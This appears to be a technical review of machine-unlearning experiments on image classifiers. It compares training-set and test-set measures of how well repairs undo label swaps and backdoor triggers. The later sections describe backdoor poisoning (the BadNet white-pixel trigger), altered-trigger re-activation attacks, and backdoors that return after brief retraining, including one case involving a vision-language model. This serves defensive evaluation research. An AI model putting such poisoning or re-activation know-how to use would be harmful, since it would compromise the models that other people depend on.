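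On CIFAR-100, the original model confused 35% of the test maples and oaks. The rate is probably below half because the model gave many of these pictures a third label, such as another kind of tree.

Interclass confusion differs from the same number of random swaps mainly in where the test errors fall. It concentrates them in two classes, while random swaps spread them thinly over ten, so an evaluator can test just the two confused classes and see a large effect. It does not necessarily cause many more test errors overall. With 4,000 random swaps, full retraining lowered test error by 5.5 percentage points. With 4,000 cat and dog swaps, in the same kind of network, it lowered test error from 16.0% to 9.3%, or 6.7 points.

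Concentrating label errors in two classes also changes what a learning method can recover, because when half the labels in each class are swapped, the correct label is no longer the most common one. Goel and colleagues (2024) cite a theoretical result that random label flips do the most harm to the best possible classifier when they are confined to two classes.

### How much of the damage a repair undoes

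To produce repairs of different strength, Goel and colleagues (2022) again froze the earlier layers of their 110-layer network, but this time they continued training the last 10 or 50 layers on the retain set instead of retraining them from scratch, which takes longer. They counted confused pictures after different numbers of epochs (passes through the data).

We can express each repair as the share of the gap between the original and the retrained model that it closes:

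share closed = (original − repaired) / (original − retrained).

The table gives the CIFAR-10 counts and the shares calculated from them. For the last 10 layers after 30 epochs, the training-side share is (3,016 − 1,226) / (3,016 − 390) = 1,790 / 2,626, or 68%. The test-side share is (927 − 335) / (927 − 184) = 592 / 743, or 80%.

| Model | Swapped training pictures confused (of 4,000) | Test pictures confused (of 2,000) | Training gap closed | Test gap closed |
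|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,016 | 927 | – | – |
| Last 10 layers, 6 epochs | 1,453 | 408 | 60% | 70% |
| Last 10 layers, 30 epochs | 1,226 | 335 | 68% | 80% |
| Last 50 layers, 6 epochs | 758 | 251 | 86% | 91% |
| Last 50 layers, 30 epochs | 569 | 229 | 93% | 94% |
| Retrained from scratch | 390 | 184 | – | – |

The four repairs ranked in the same order on both measurements, so either could have been used to pick the best one. But the training-side figure underestimated the test-side figure by 10 to 12 points for the weaker repairs. Sampling error is only about 2 points on the test side and 1 on the training side, so chance selection of pictures does not explain the difference.

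The retrained model suggests an explanation. It confused 9.8% of the swapped pictures and 9.2% of the test pictures, so forgotten pictures behave like unseen ones here too. This means we can split the training-side error of any of these models into two parts:

training-side error = test-side error + memorised part.

The test-side error is the model's confusion between cats and dogs in general. The memorised part is the extra confusion on pictures whose wrong labels it trained on. This extra confusion is close to the average of Feldman's memorisation score. Separating the two assumes that the swapped pictures are typical of their classes.

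For the original model, the training-side error of 75.4% consists of 46.4% general confusion and a memorised part of 29.1%. After 30 epochs on the last 10 layers, general confusion is 16.8% and the memorised part is 13.9%. For the retrained model, the figures are 9.2% and 0.6%. The repair has closed 80% of the gap in general confusion but only 53% of the gap in memorisation. The 68% on the training side is a weighted average of the two:

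training gap closed = w · (test gap closed) + (1 − w) · (memorised gap closed),

where w is the test gap divided by the training gap, both in percentage points. Here w is 0.57. Training-side recovery matches test-side recovery if the model has memorised almost nothing, or if the repair happens to remove both kinds of damage at the same rate. The 50-layer repair came close to the second case, closing about 92% of the memorised gap and 94% of the general one.

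It makes sense that continued training removes general confusion faster. The retain set still has 4,000 cats and dogs, all now correctly labelled, so the network can learn a distinction that the evenly split labels had obscured. Goel and colleagues make a related conjecture, that a method must be able to learn as well as erase to pass this test. By contrast, once the swapped pictures are gone, nothing in the data directly contradicts the answers the network has stored for them, so those answers change only as a side effect of other updates.

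The CIFAR-100 results look different at first. After 30 epochs on the last 50 layers, the number of confused training pictures fell from 395 to 108, closing 87% of the gap to the retrained model's 64. The number of confused test pictures fell from 70 to 47, closing only 59% of the gap to the retrained model's 31. The makeup of the training gap is also different, with about three quarters of it coming from memorisation on CIFAR-100. A method could therefore score well on the training pictures while doing rather little for new ones.

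However, the second figure comes from only 200 test pictures. The sampling error on a count of 47 is about six pictures, or 15 percentage points in the share of the gap closed. When Goel and colleagues continued the same repair to 62 epochs, the test count fell to 36 and the test share rose to 87%, while the training share rose only from 87% to 93%. The CIFAR-100 figures are compatible with a real difference between the training and test sets, but they are too noisy to establish one.

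Overall test accuracy would have been even less useful on CIFAR-100, because the original and retrained models differ by only 39 confused pictures, or 0.4% of the 10,000 in the test set.

### Fine-tuning, and methods that push the errors elsewhere

Results from a wider range of methods show how far apart the two measurements can be. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, swapped labels between the first two classes of several datasets, which in CIFAR-10 are airplanes and automobiles. On the test set, they count confusions between the two classes, as Goel and colleagues do, and report the share of pictures from the two classes that get any wrong label, which is one minus healing on the test set. On the training set, they score answers against the swapped labels, so they record whether an answer has changed but not whether it is now right.

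The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning continues training the whole network on the retain set. NegGrad+ does this and also pushes the network away from the swapped labels on the forget set. SCRUB alternates between moving the network's outputs away from the original model's on the forget set and keeping them close on the retain set.

| Method | Swapped pictures that keep the swapped label | Test pictures confused (of 2,000) | Test error on the two classes |
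|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 356 | 31.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 255 | 26.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 19.9% | 46 | 41.1% |
| SCRUB | 4.6% | 30 | 15.1% |
| Retraining from scratch | 1.4% | 31 | 14.8% |

Kurmanji and colleagues report swapping 2,000 labels in each class, which would be half of its training pictures. The original network should then have confused nearly 1,000 test pictures, but it confused only 356, so the real share of swapped labels may have been smaller. This discrepancy does not affect the comparison between methods.

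After fine-tuning, the model still predicted the swapped label for every mislabelled training picture, but 31% of the gap in test confusion had closed. Checking only the training pictures would have suggested that fine-tuning had no effect. Kurmanji and colleagues tested two kinds of network on four datasets, two made from CIFAR-10 and two from photographs of celebrities' faces. In all eight combinations, fine-tuning closed a larger share of the gap in test confusion than of the gap on the training set. On the larger set of faces, for example, it closed 66% of the test gap and 49% of the training gap for one network, and 84% and 70% for the other.

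For repairs that only continue training on the retain set, recovery on the training set seems to underestimate recovery on new pictures. This does not hold for every method. NTK forgetting, which approximates the retrained model's parameters, closed 67% of the training gap and 54% of the test gap in one of the small CIFAR experiments, but 50% and 60% respectively on the small set of faces. Each experiment had only 200 test pictures, so these differences could be noise.

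NegGrad+ has a more serious problem, because its test error on airplanes and automobiles rose from 31% to 41%, lowering healing on the test set from 69% to 59%. The error rose even though NegGrad+ removed four fifths of the swapped labels and reduced test confusion from 356 pictures to 46. Of the roughly 820 test pictures it got wrong, about 775 received a label other than airplane or automobile.

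As with SSD on the flipped pairs in MUBox, the favourable figures measure only how often the network gives one particular wrong answer, and H_train might have revealed the damage. The network also misclassified 20% of the correctly labelled training pictures from the two classes, so even checking the retain set would have raised doubts.

### Comparing models that were trained differently

Developers can reduce the memorised part before unlearning. When Goel and colleagues (2022) trained the original model, they tried two common ways of limiting overfitting. They tried early stopping, with half the number of epochs, and CutMix, which pastes a patch from one training picture onto another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each covers. Both greatly reduced confusion on the swapped training pictures but left confusion on unseen pictures about the same.

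A classifier trained with CutMix would therefore do much better on the swapped training pictures than one trained without it, even before either was repaired. On new pictures of cats and dogs, the two would perform about the same. When models are trained with different procedures, a higher H_train can mean only that a model memorises less.

Nakkiran and Bansal's results seem to conflict with this. They scrambled CIFAR-10 labels according to a random pattern and compared a network's mistakes on training and test pictures during training. Early in training, the network made fewer of the mistakes it learned from those labels on both sets of pictures. A different kind of classifier, trained on handwritten digits with varying amounts of regularisation (a penalty that discourages close fitting), behaved the same way.

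The difference probably depends on whether the correct label is still the most common one in each class. It was in the random pattern that Nakkiran and Bansal describe, where each class kept its correct label half the time and the other half was divided between two wrong labels. A network that did not fit the noise could therefore still learn the correct label. When half of the cats are labelled "dog", the two labels are equally common. Early stopping then prevents the network from memorising individual pictures, but it gives the network no information about which label is correct. If this is right, the result with CutMix and early stopping depends on the even split, and the same techniques should improve both measurements when 30% of the labels are swapped.

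Lower memorisation in the original model still helped with repair. When Goel and colleagues retrained only the last 10 layers of a model trained with both techniques, it recovered almost as well as an ordinary model with its last 50 layers retrained, especially on unseen pictures. The training-side figure therefore poorly predicted how the two original models performed on new pictures, but it corresponded to how easily each could be repaired.

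Goel and colleagues recommend comparing unlearning methods on the same original model. When that isn't possible, measuring each repair against its own original model and retrained baseline, as the shares above do, removes differences in the starting point. The training-side share can still differ from the test-side share, because the weight w depends on how much each original model memorised.

### When only a few labels are swapped

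When fewer labels are swapped, the effect on unseen pictures shrinks, but the model can still give each swapped training picture its wrong label. Goel and colleagues (2024) varied the number of swaps and measured accuracy against the correct labels on both unseen pictures and the swapped training pictures. Their smallest experiments swapped 1% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and 0.2% in CIFAR-100. Neither showed a clear effect on unseen pictures of the affected classes. On the swapped training pictures, the models still gave wrong answers after unlearning, and the methods differed clearly. Goel and colleagues advise checking training and unseen pictures separately, especially when the corrupted set is small.

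The effect is hard to detect because it is small. Swapping 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels changes 500 labels, or 5% of the 10,000 cats and dogs. If the network reproduced this noise in full, it would confuse about 100 more of the 2,000 test cats and dogs. In the 2022 experiments, a network retrained without any swapped labels still confused 184, so the damage would be smaller than the ordinary confusion. In CIFAR-100, 100 swaps affect 10% of the maples and oaks, which would add at most about 20 confused pictures to a test set of 200. A partial repair would change the number of confused pictures by only a fraction of these amounts.

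The 2022 experiments had similar results. Goel and colleagues could detect incomplete repair on the training set with 1% of the dataset corrupted, but needed 5% to detect it on unseen pictures.

How much the leftover errors matter depends on what the model is for. If it will only classify new pictures, a developer can reasonably tolerate a few hundred memorised mistakes that have no measurable effect elsewhere. The same mistakes would matter in a photo archive that runs the model on its own training pictures, or in a system that often receives near-copies of them. A low H_train at this scale is good evidence that the network still stores the wrong labels, but weak evidence that users will notice errors on new pictures of cats and dogs.

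## Backdoor triggers: one learned rule governs both training and test images

Swapping a few hundred labels between cats and dogs has almost no measurable effect on new pictures, but a hundred poisoned images (training images with a backdoor trigger and the attacker's label) can be enough to make a network misclassify most new images that contain the trigger. The same learned link between the trigger and the label causes the errors on both training and test images, so H_train should predict H_test better for triggers than for swapped labels.

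### Three white pixels and the label "airplane"

Goel and colleagues (2024) used a simple attack called BadNet in their benchmark. In the bottom-right corner of some training images, they turned about three pixels white (0.3% of a 32-by-32 CIFAR image), and they relabelled those images as class zero, which in CIFAR-10 is "airplane". They poisoned 100, 500 or 1,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (0.2%, 1% or 2%). They then compared retraining from scratch, fine-tuning, SSD, SCRUB and Bad Teacher, which trains the network to imitate a randomly initialised one on the forget set.

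The poisoned images come from every class in the dataset, including cats, ships and frogs, and have only the white pattern in common. During training, they all move the parameters towards associating that pattern with "airplane". Correctly labelled images counteract the effect of random label swaps, but no images counteract this association, because every image with the pattern is labelled "airplane".

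Networks also learn the link between the trigger and its target label early. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which networks acquired a backdoor within a few passes through the data and only then adapted gradually to the ordinary task. By contrast, networks fit random wrong labels last.

The SSD results support the idea of a single rule. For each parameter, SSD computes how much more it matters to the forget set than to the retain set, then shrinks the parameters with the highest ratios. Goel and colleagues found a few parameters with ratios as high as about 800 for the trigger, while none reached 200 for interclass confusion. Shrinking the highest-ratio parameters restored correct answers on triggered images, even when the forget set held only a tenth of the poisoned images, but it did not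 repair interclass confusion. The successful repair is better evidence than the ratios, because if the network had stored 500 poisoned images separately, weakening the parameters that mattered to 50 of them should not have corrected its answers for the other 450.

### Healing on the poisoned images and on new ones

Goel and colleagues plotted how often models predicted the correct labels for test images with the trigger and for the poisoned training images. The trends across methods were similar for both, although accuracy after unlearning was higher on the training images. On the test images, the results with 0.2% and 2% of the data poisoned agreed with those at 1%.

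A simple model accounts for the agreement. Suppose a repair leaves the link active for a share s of triggered images. The network answers "airplane" for those and classifies the rest by their ordinary content, with accuracy a. If a share p₀ of the images really are airplanes, then

H ≈ s · p₀ + (1 − s) · a.

The trigger is the same on training and test images, so s should be about the same too. As a repair lowers s, H_train and H_test rise together. The difference between them is

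H_train − H_test ≈ (1 − s) · (a_train − a_test).

Before any repair, s is close to 1 and both measures are around 10% on CIFAR-10, because a tenth of the images are airplanes. A complete repair raises both to the network's ordinary accuracy of about 90%. So a thousand poisoned images can change H_test by about 80 percentage points, whereas a thousand random swaps change it by less than two.

Under the model, H_train will also end up higher than H_test if the network recognises the content of the poisoned training images better than that of the test images. Goel and colleagues say this is to be expected of training images, but that explanation seems incomplete. Networks usually do better on training images because they have fitted the correct labels, and about nine in ten of the poisoned images had wrong ones. The rest were already airplanes, so their labels were correct. If the network classifies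 all of those correctly and 90% of the others, H_train will be only about one point above H_test. The network may also have learned something about the content of the mislabelled images, but this is a guess.

Retraining without the poisoned images should nearly eliminate the gap, as it did for the deleted pictures in Hoang and colleagues' experiments. H_train can therefore rank repairs of the same model, but it may slightly overstate how well each repair works on new images.

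Damage to the network as a whole also limits healing, because it lowers a. On CIFAR-10, SSD reduced accuracy on images without the trigger by an average of 8.9 points, from 90.5% to about 82%, so even if it had removed the link completely, it could not have healed many more than 82% of triggered test images. The other methods changed accuracy on images without the trigger by less than a point.

With a fixed trigger, H_test is easier to measure precisely than H_train, whereas H_train was much easier to measure for random swaps. Anyone who can copy the white pixels can stamp them on all 10,000 test images, which gives a sampling error of about 0.3 points at 90% accuracy, compared with 3 points for 100 poisoned training images. The test images also come with correct labels, while somebody has to relabel the poisoned ones. Goel and colleagues suggest that a well-repaired network could help with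 the relabelling, but scoring the same network against those labels would be circular. H_train is most useful when developers cannot reproduce the trigger, for example because the attacker varied it from image to image.

### Attack success rate and healing

Security researchers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, also reports "robust accuracy", the share of triggered images that receive their original class. Robust accuracy on test images is the same as H_test. In the benchmark's definitions, the two rates add up to at most 100%, and the remainder is the share of images that receive some third label. If a network switches from classifying a triggered frog as an airplane to classifying it as a deer, the ASR falls but robust accuracy does not rise.

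In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) expect most unlearning methods to fail at healing, even if they make the model forget the trigger, because of how they induce forgetting. Bad Teacher, whose random outputs are rarely correct, did poorly in Goel and colleagues' benchmark.

The same benchmark includes a case where forgetting and healing coincide. PCam's tissue scans have only two labels, depending on whether cancer has spread to the tissue, so a network that stops giving the wrong label has to give the right one. SCRUB, which pushes the network away from its original answers on the forget set, did much better on PCam than on triggered CIFAR images, where the network could switch to many other wrong labels.

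The attack success rate also has a floor that depends on the test set. In the backdoor experiments for *MUBox*, Li and colleagues stamped a 4-by-4-pixel patch on 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled them as class zero, airplanes. Even after retraining without the poisoned images, the attack success rate was about 10%, because a tenth of the test images are airplanes and the retrained network correctly classifies them with or without the patch.

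This can give a repaired network and a ruined one the same score. Suppose there are 1,000 triggered test images, 100 of them airplanes, and a repaired network has 93% accuracy in every class. It labels 93 of the airplanes correctly. It also misclassifies 63 of the other 900 images, and if those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 7 of them are "airplane". The attack success rate is then 100 in 1,000, or 10%. A ruined network that labels images at random also outputs "airplane" 100 times, which gives the same rate. Healing is 93% for the repaired network and 10% for the ruined one.

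Evaluators can avoid the floor by leaving out images that belong to the attacker's class. When a published rate includes them, and the network still recognises nearly all of them, an approximate correction is

ASR without the target class ≈ (ASR − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

In *MUBox*, the FCS method preserved accuracy on clean images but left an attack success rate of 35%. The correction gives (0.35 − 0.10) / 0.90, so the trigger still worked on about 28% of the images it could have affected. L-CODEC made the network classify almost every image as "airplane", with an attack success rate near 100% and 10% accuracy on clean images. MSG, CT and NIU also left high attack success rates. Li and colleagues judged the other methods successful because they combined low attack success with high accuracy on clean images, which makes healing likely but does not measure it.

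The share of poisoned training images that get the attacker's label has the same floor, because some of those images really are airplanes. Schoepf and colleagues weaken parameters in steps until this share, measured on the poisoned images that have been identified, falls to a set fraction of its original value (they used 20%). When they set the threshold below roughly 10%, the method started to damage the network, because the share could only fall further if the network misclassified real airplanes. When they set it above about 50%, the method stopped before it had removed the trigger. An evaluator who requires every poisoned image to change its label is therefore requiring the network to misclassify some of them. Some attackers poison only images that already belong to the target class, which leaves no wrong labels for the training-set check to detect.

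Averages over classes can also hide damage. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song et al., 2026) describes a CIFAR-100 network whose attack success rate fell to 0.05% after a repair, while its accuracy on clean images rose by 0.7 points. But in each of three repetitions, at least one class lost 24 to 26 points of accuracy. With 100 classes of equal size, a 25-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.25 points, and gains in other classes can cancel it. Average healing would presumably hide the loss in the same way, since a network that no longer recognises clean images of a class will not recognise triggered ones either.

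### Altered triggers and backdoors that come back

H_train and most measurements of H_test use the trigger exactly as it appeared in training. A network could score well on both and still respond to the trigger when it is moved or slightly altered.

Attackers can vary the trigger's placement during training. Schoepf and colleagues compared three kinds of trigger on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs: the usual fixed patch, a patch in a randomly chosen corner, and a faint wave across the whole image. The table gives accuracy on triggered test images as a percentage of the accuracy of a network retrained without any poison, averaged over forget sets of different sizes.

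| Trigger | Before repair | After the best repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 12.6% | 97.3% |
| Patch in a random corner | 56.3% | 97.7% |
| Wave across the image | 14.3% | 80.8% |

The network learned a weaker rule from the moving patch, since more than half of its correct answers stayed correct when the patch was present. The wave was the hardest to remove, which Schoepf and colleagues suggest may be because it is more entangled with the rest of the picture. They tested each network with the kind of trigger it had trained on, so the results do not show whether a repair for one corner would also work for the other three.

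*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) gives more direct evidence about altered trigger patterns. For repaired networks, it searched for one small change to the trigger that would make it work again on all images. Each pixel could change by at most 5% of its full range. On CIFAR-10, the original trigger succeeded on an average of 2.4% of images after a repair called FST. The altered trigger succeeded on 96.5% when the attacker could read the network's parameters, and on 55.3% when the attacker could only submit images and see the scores.

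Small, carefully chosen changes can fool almost any image network, backdoored or not, so the important comparison is with networks that never had a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues made it for attackers who can read the parameters:

| Network and dataset | Success on clean networks | Success on repaired networks | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 8.9 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 31.3 |
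| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% | 13.8 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 16.4 |

Most of the success on CIFAR-10 therefore reflects ordinary fragility. For attackers who could only query the ResNet-18, the difference was just three points, 57.0% against 59.9%. The Tiny ImageNet results are much stronger evidence that part of the backdoor remained. Wherever repaired networks do worse than clean ones, the affected domain also includes images with altered triggers, so stamping the original trigger on test images covers only part of that domain.

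Zhu and colleagues also compared the activity of trigger-related neurons in the repaired, backdoored and clean networks, on a scale where the clean network scores 0 and the backdoored one scores 1. Many repaired networks had high scores even though the original trigger hardly ever worked on them.

Further training can also reveal remnants of a backdoor. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, trained repaired networks for five passes on 1,000 images. A few of these images, fewer than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor, carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The attack success rate returned to about 82% and 85% on average for the two repair methods that had otherwise performed best. The repaired networks must have kept something that made the backdoor easier to relearn, because networks that had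 never had a backdoor stayed at low rates after the same training.

One repair did last. Min and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored networks on real triggered images with their correct labels. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this reduced attack success from 99.1% to 1.3%, averaged over four attacks, and the extra training raised it only to 2.2%. (Rates this low on CIFAR-10 imply that the test excluded images from the attacker's class.)

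Min and colleagues blended the parameters of each repaired network with those of the backdoored one to see why this repair was different. For the other repairs, attack success passed 20% once the backdoored network made up somewhat more than half of the blend. For the lasting repair, which used correctly labelled triggered images, attack success stayed low until that share passed 80%. This repair had moved the parameters further from the backdoor, a difference that accuracy on triggered images does not measure.

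Min and colleagues also built an attack that makes small changes to the triggered images and needs no further training. It raised attack success on repaired networks by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean ones. Their first version had fooled clean networks too, so they added a penalty for fooling a properly repaired network, which they used as a stand-in for a clean one. The contrast between repaired and clean networks is therefore less informative than it looks.

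Newer work has repeated the retraining result. Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that attack success rose above 80% in most cases for three leading repair methods, while clean networks again resisted the attack. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) extends the test to a model that produces text about images. After two existing repairs, retraining with 50 poisoned samples restored high attack success, which returned more slowly after the paper's new method. The paper compares repaired models with an unrepaired one but not with a clean one, so some of the return could be new learning from the retraining data, which contained up to 500 poisoned samples.

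H_test can be correct when measured even if the backdoor returns after retraining. If nobody retrains the network or alters the trigger, its users may never see the difference. The backdoor's return matters more when developers release a model for others to fine-tune on unchecked data. The developers could repeat the brief retraining on a copy of the repaired model and on a clean model of the same design, and compare how quickly each picks up the trigger.

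A method's published results are a poor substitute for testing the model at hand. In *TARE* (2026), the same fine-tuning defence left an average attack success rate of 1.5% on one set of backdoored models and 36.9% on another.

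## Three corruptions compared in one experiment

The evidence so far comes from separate experiments with different networks, numbers of corrupted examples and repair methods, so the contrast between triggers and random swaps could partly reflect those differences. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory*, Schoepf and colleagues tested all three corruptions on the same network and dataset, with the same number of corrupted examples. They also plotted healing on the training set against healing on the test set across their repaired models, so their experiment is the most direct test of whether one predicts the other.

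### The design

The network was a ResNet-9, trained on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs with 1,000 training images corrupted by random swaps, two-class swaps or the white-pixel trigger. The researchers varied the discovery rate from 10% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and ran each combination with three random seeds. With three corruptions, ten discovery rates and three seeds, each repair method produced 90 repaired models for each kind of original network.

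Retraining, fine-tuning, SCRUB and Bad Teacher all make use of the retain set. Three other methods use only the forget set:

- Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the labels in the forget set.
- Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), borrowed from work on language models, does the same but compares the network's loss with its loss before unlearning, which keeps the network from collapsing.
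- Potion weakens parameters in steps, as in the trigger experiments above.

The trigger and the two-class swap came from the 2024 benchmark by Goel and colleagues, who scored repairs on unseen test images. Schoepf and colleagues scored repairs on the corrupted training images instead, and used the scatter plot to justify the change.

### What the scatter plot shows

Schoepf and colleagues describe a nearly linear relationship between H_train and H_test for triggers. For random swaps, they found little correlation because H_test hardly varied. They also state more strongly that there is no connection between the training and test sets for low-regularity corruption. They say less about swaps between two classes, except that test results vary little when regularity is lower.

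They conclude that H_train is the better figure to report, because it gives much the same information as H_test with triggers and can distinguish repairs that H_test cannot with random swaps. They use the utility score to capture any wider damage, and measure it on clean test images so that a model cannot score well by overfitting its training data.

The result for triggers is what we'd expect if one learned rule applies to both sets of images, and it holds across repair methods that work in very different ways. But Schoepf and colleagues report no correlation coefficient or slope. A relationship can be linear even if H_test rises by only half a point for each point of H_train, in which case H_train would rank repairs correctly but overestimate how well they work.

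A strong overall correlation can also come from two clusters. Suppose half the repaired models fail completely, with both measures near 10%, and half succeed, with H_train near 90% and H_test near 85%. If the scores within each cluster vary independently by about 3 points, the correlation over all the models is 0.99. H_train would reliably separate success from failure but would not help choose between two successful repairs. Clusters are plausible here because Schoepf and colleagues note that forgetting tends to happen suddenly rather than gradually. Correlations among only the successful repairs would show whether H_train can help choose between them.

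### No connection, or too little variation to see one

The plot can't support a claim as strong as "no connection". When Goel and colleagues randomly swapped 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels in 2022, more thorough repairs lowered test error at every step. Schoepf and colleagues swapped 2%, so the same connection could be present but much harder to see.

The meaning of H_test is also unclear for random swaps, because they don't single out any test images and Schoepf and colleagues do not specify which ones they used. H_test is the same number as utility if they used the whole test set, and a noisier estimate of utility if they used a random part of it. Either way, the plot for random swaps compares H_train with ordinary test accuracy.

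This matters because the researchers excluded every model with utility below 80%, on the grounds that unlearning had destroyed it. For random swaps, utility is the quantity on the test axis, so the exclusion restricts that axis directly. Average utility was at most about 92% for any method, so nearly all the remaining models must fall between 80% and about 92%. For triggers, a model with 90% utility can have any H_test from about 10% to 90%, so the same rule barely restricts the test axis. Restricting the range of one variable usually weakens a correlation, and here the restriction mainly affects random swaps.

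Excluding these models still made sense, because a wrecked network gets most images wrong in both sets. Including many of them would have produced a correlation unrelated to healing.

We can estimate how strong the correlation should be if repairing random swaps does help on new images. Earlier experiments suggest that 1,000 swaps lower test accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 points. If repairs were spread evenly between healing nothing and healing everything, the standard deviation s of their true test accuracies would be that range divided by √12, or 0.3 to 0.5 points. The three runs that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation e of about 0.4 points. The expected correlation is then

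r = s / √(s² + e²) ≈ 0.6 to 0.8.

Three runs give only a rough value for e, but on these numbers, variation between seeds would not hide the connection. The points would look almost flat if both axes had the same scale, because H_test would rise by only one or two points when H_train rose by 90. A coefficient calculated from them should still be clearly positive.

The low correlation more likely comes from pooling different kinds of network. The plot covers all the ResNet-9 experiments, including full-size and half-size networks and some trained with example-tied dropout, which stores swapped labels in neurons that the developers later switch off. Before any repair, the half-size networks with example-tied dropout averaged 42 points higher on healing than the ordinary full-size ones, but 2.9 points lower on utility. That drop in utility is larger than the whole gain from repairing 1,000 random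 swaps. A positive relationship within each kind of network could therefore easily disappear when the results are plotted together.

So the plot suggests that with 2% random swaps, H_train is of very little use for predicting test accuracy across a mixed collection of models. To test whether the two are connected, an experimenter would have to compare repairs of the same original network, preferably with more swapped labels.

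### Equal numbers of images, unequal shares of the affected domain

Schoepf and colleagues corrupted 1,000 images with each of the three corruptions, but this does not isolate the effect of regularity, because 1,000 images make up very different shares of the training images in each affected domain. The last column of the table gives a rough upper estimate, based on the experiments in earlier sections, of how much a complete repair could change H_test.

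| Corruption | Affected domain | Share of its training images that are corrupted | Possible change in H_test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random swaps | All images | 2% | 1–2 points |
| Two-class swaps | Cats and dogs | 10% | about 9 points |
| Trigger | Images with the white pixels | 100% | about 80 points |

A complete repair raises H_train by roughly 80 to 90 points in all three rows. A plot of the two measures would therefore be steep for triggers and almost flat for random swaps, even if the connection were equally real in both.

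The small number of swaps also limits what can be concluded from the experiment about two-class swaps. Goel and colleagues needed to corrupt 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data in their main two-class test to see clear effects on unseen images, while Schoepf and colleagues used a fifth as many swaps.

A trigger is easy to learn partly because no correctly labelled image carries it, so regularity and the corrupted share are hard to separate completely. But an experimenter could vary the share within each corruption, for example by randomly swapping 20% or 40% of all labels, or by putting the white pixels on some images that keep their correct labels. If H_test then became more variable for random swaps and less variable for triggers, some of the contrast that Schoepf and colleagues attribute to regularity would be due to the share.

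### Redirecting the corruption into neurons that can be thrown away

Schoepf and colleagues also introduced a repair method of their own, Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM). Methods that train on the retain set can relearn the corruption from examples that nobody has found, whereas methods that avoid the retain set tend to damage the network. REM trains on all the data, and tries to control where in the network the corruption ends up:

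1. Expand: add new channels, with random starting values, to each layer of the trained network.
2. Remove: apply NPO to the original part of the network until it gives fewer than 20% of the forget set their corrupted labels. This also lowers utility.
3. Repair: train the expanded network on the entire training set, including the forget set with its wrong labels. Every image passes through all of the original part and a fixed fifth of the new part. That fifth is chosen at random for most images, but all the images in the forget set share the same one. During this step, NPO continues to push the corrupted labels out of the original part.
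4. Drop: discard the new channels and keep the original part.

The shared path is meant to carry the corruption. All the images in the forget set train it together, so it quickly learns whatever wrong answers they have in common, while NPO penalises the original part for giving those answers. The correctly labelled images restore the original part's accuracy. REM repeats the removal and repair steps for up to ten epochs, and on average takes about 11% as long as the original training.

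Each undiscovered corrupted image gets its own random path, which only partly overlaps with the shared one. Schoepf and colleagues consider this the method's main weakness. As an upper limit, they tested an idealised version that assigns paths using a full list of the corrupted images, and REM came close to its performance.

For triggers, they also tracked the redirection when half of the poisoned images had been found. At the start, the original part of the network gave the attacker's label to 99% of the poisoned images. After five epochs, it did so for about 10%, while the network with the added path still gave the attacker's label. They describe 10% as random chance, but a perfectly repaired network would score about the same, so this figure does not measure healing.

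REM, NPO, gradient ascent and Potion all use the network's predicted labels for the forget set to determine when to stop. When the discovery rate is 100%, the forget set is the whole corrupted set, so the same images are used to stop the repair and to compute H_train. This overlap is less of a problem because H_train uses the correct labels and the stopping rule uses the corrupted ones, but a test on unseen images would avoid it.

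### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Schoepf and colleagues rank methods by the product of utility and healing, so a method scores poorly if it heals the corrupted images but ruins performance on the rest. The table gives their averages over all three corruptions and all ten discovery rates, for half-size networks trained normally.

| Method | Healing (H_train) | Utility | Utility × healing |
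|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 73.4% |
| NPO | 64.8% | 87.6% | 56.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% | 55.5% |
| Retraining from scratch | 53.6% | 90.5% | 48.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 49.1% | 90.7% | 44.5% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% | 42.7% |
| Bad Teacher | 46.2% | 90.2% | 41.6% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% | 36.2% |
| None | 35.3% | 89.9% | 31.7% |

REM and retraining are indistinguishable on utility, and SCRUB and fine-tuning score slightly higher than both. NPO scores lower than the unrepaired network, although it nearly doubled average healing. An evaluator who looked only at clean test accuracy would have little reason to choose REM.

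The product therefore depends mostly on healing. Apart from Potion, utility varies by less than 4 points between the methods, while healing varies by 46. Since healing here means H_train, the ranking depends heavily on the training-set check, even for random swaps, where that check poorly predicts behaviour on new images.

Averaging over the three corruptions hides failures that matter to anyone repairing a particular model. Potion, for example, has an average healing of 49.4% and an average utility of 53.1%. The product of these averages is 26.2%, but the average of the products from the individual runs is 36.2%. The second number can be higher only if the runs with good healing also tended to have good utility. This fits Schoepf and colleagues' report that Potion works very well on triggers but badly damages the network when regularity is lower, so its average healing combines very different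 outcomes.

Gradient ascent has a similar problem. Schoepf and colleagues were surprised that such a simple method outscored many newer ones on average, but they warn that it fails for whole groups of tasks. Retraining scores well below REM because the retain set still contained some corrupted images in most runs.

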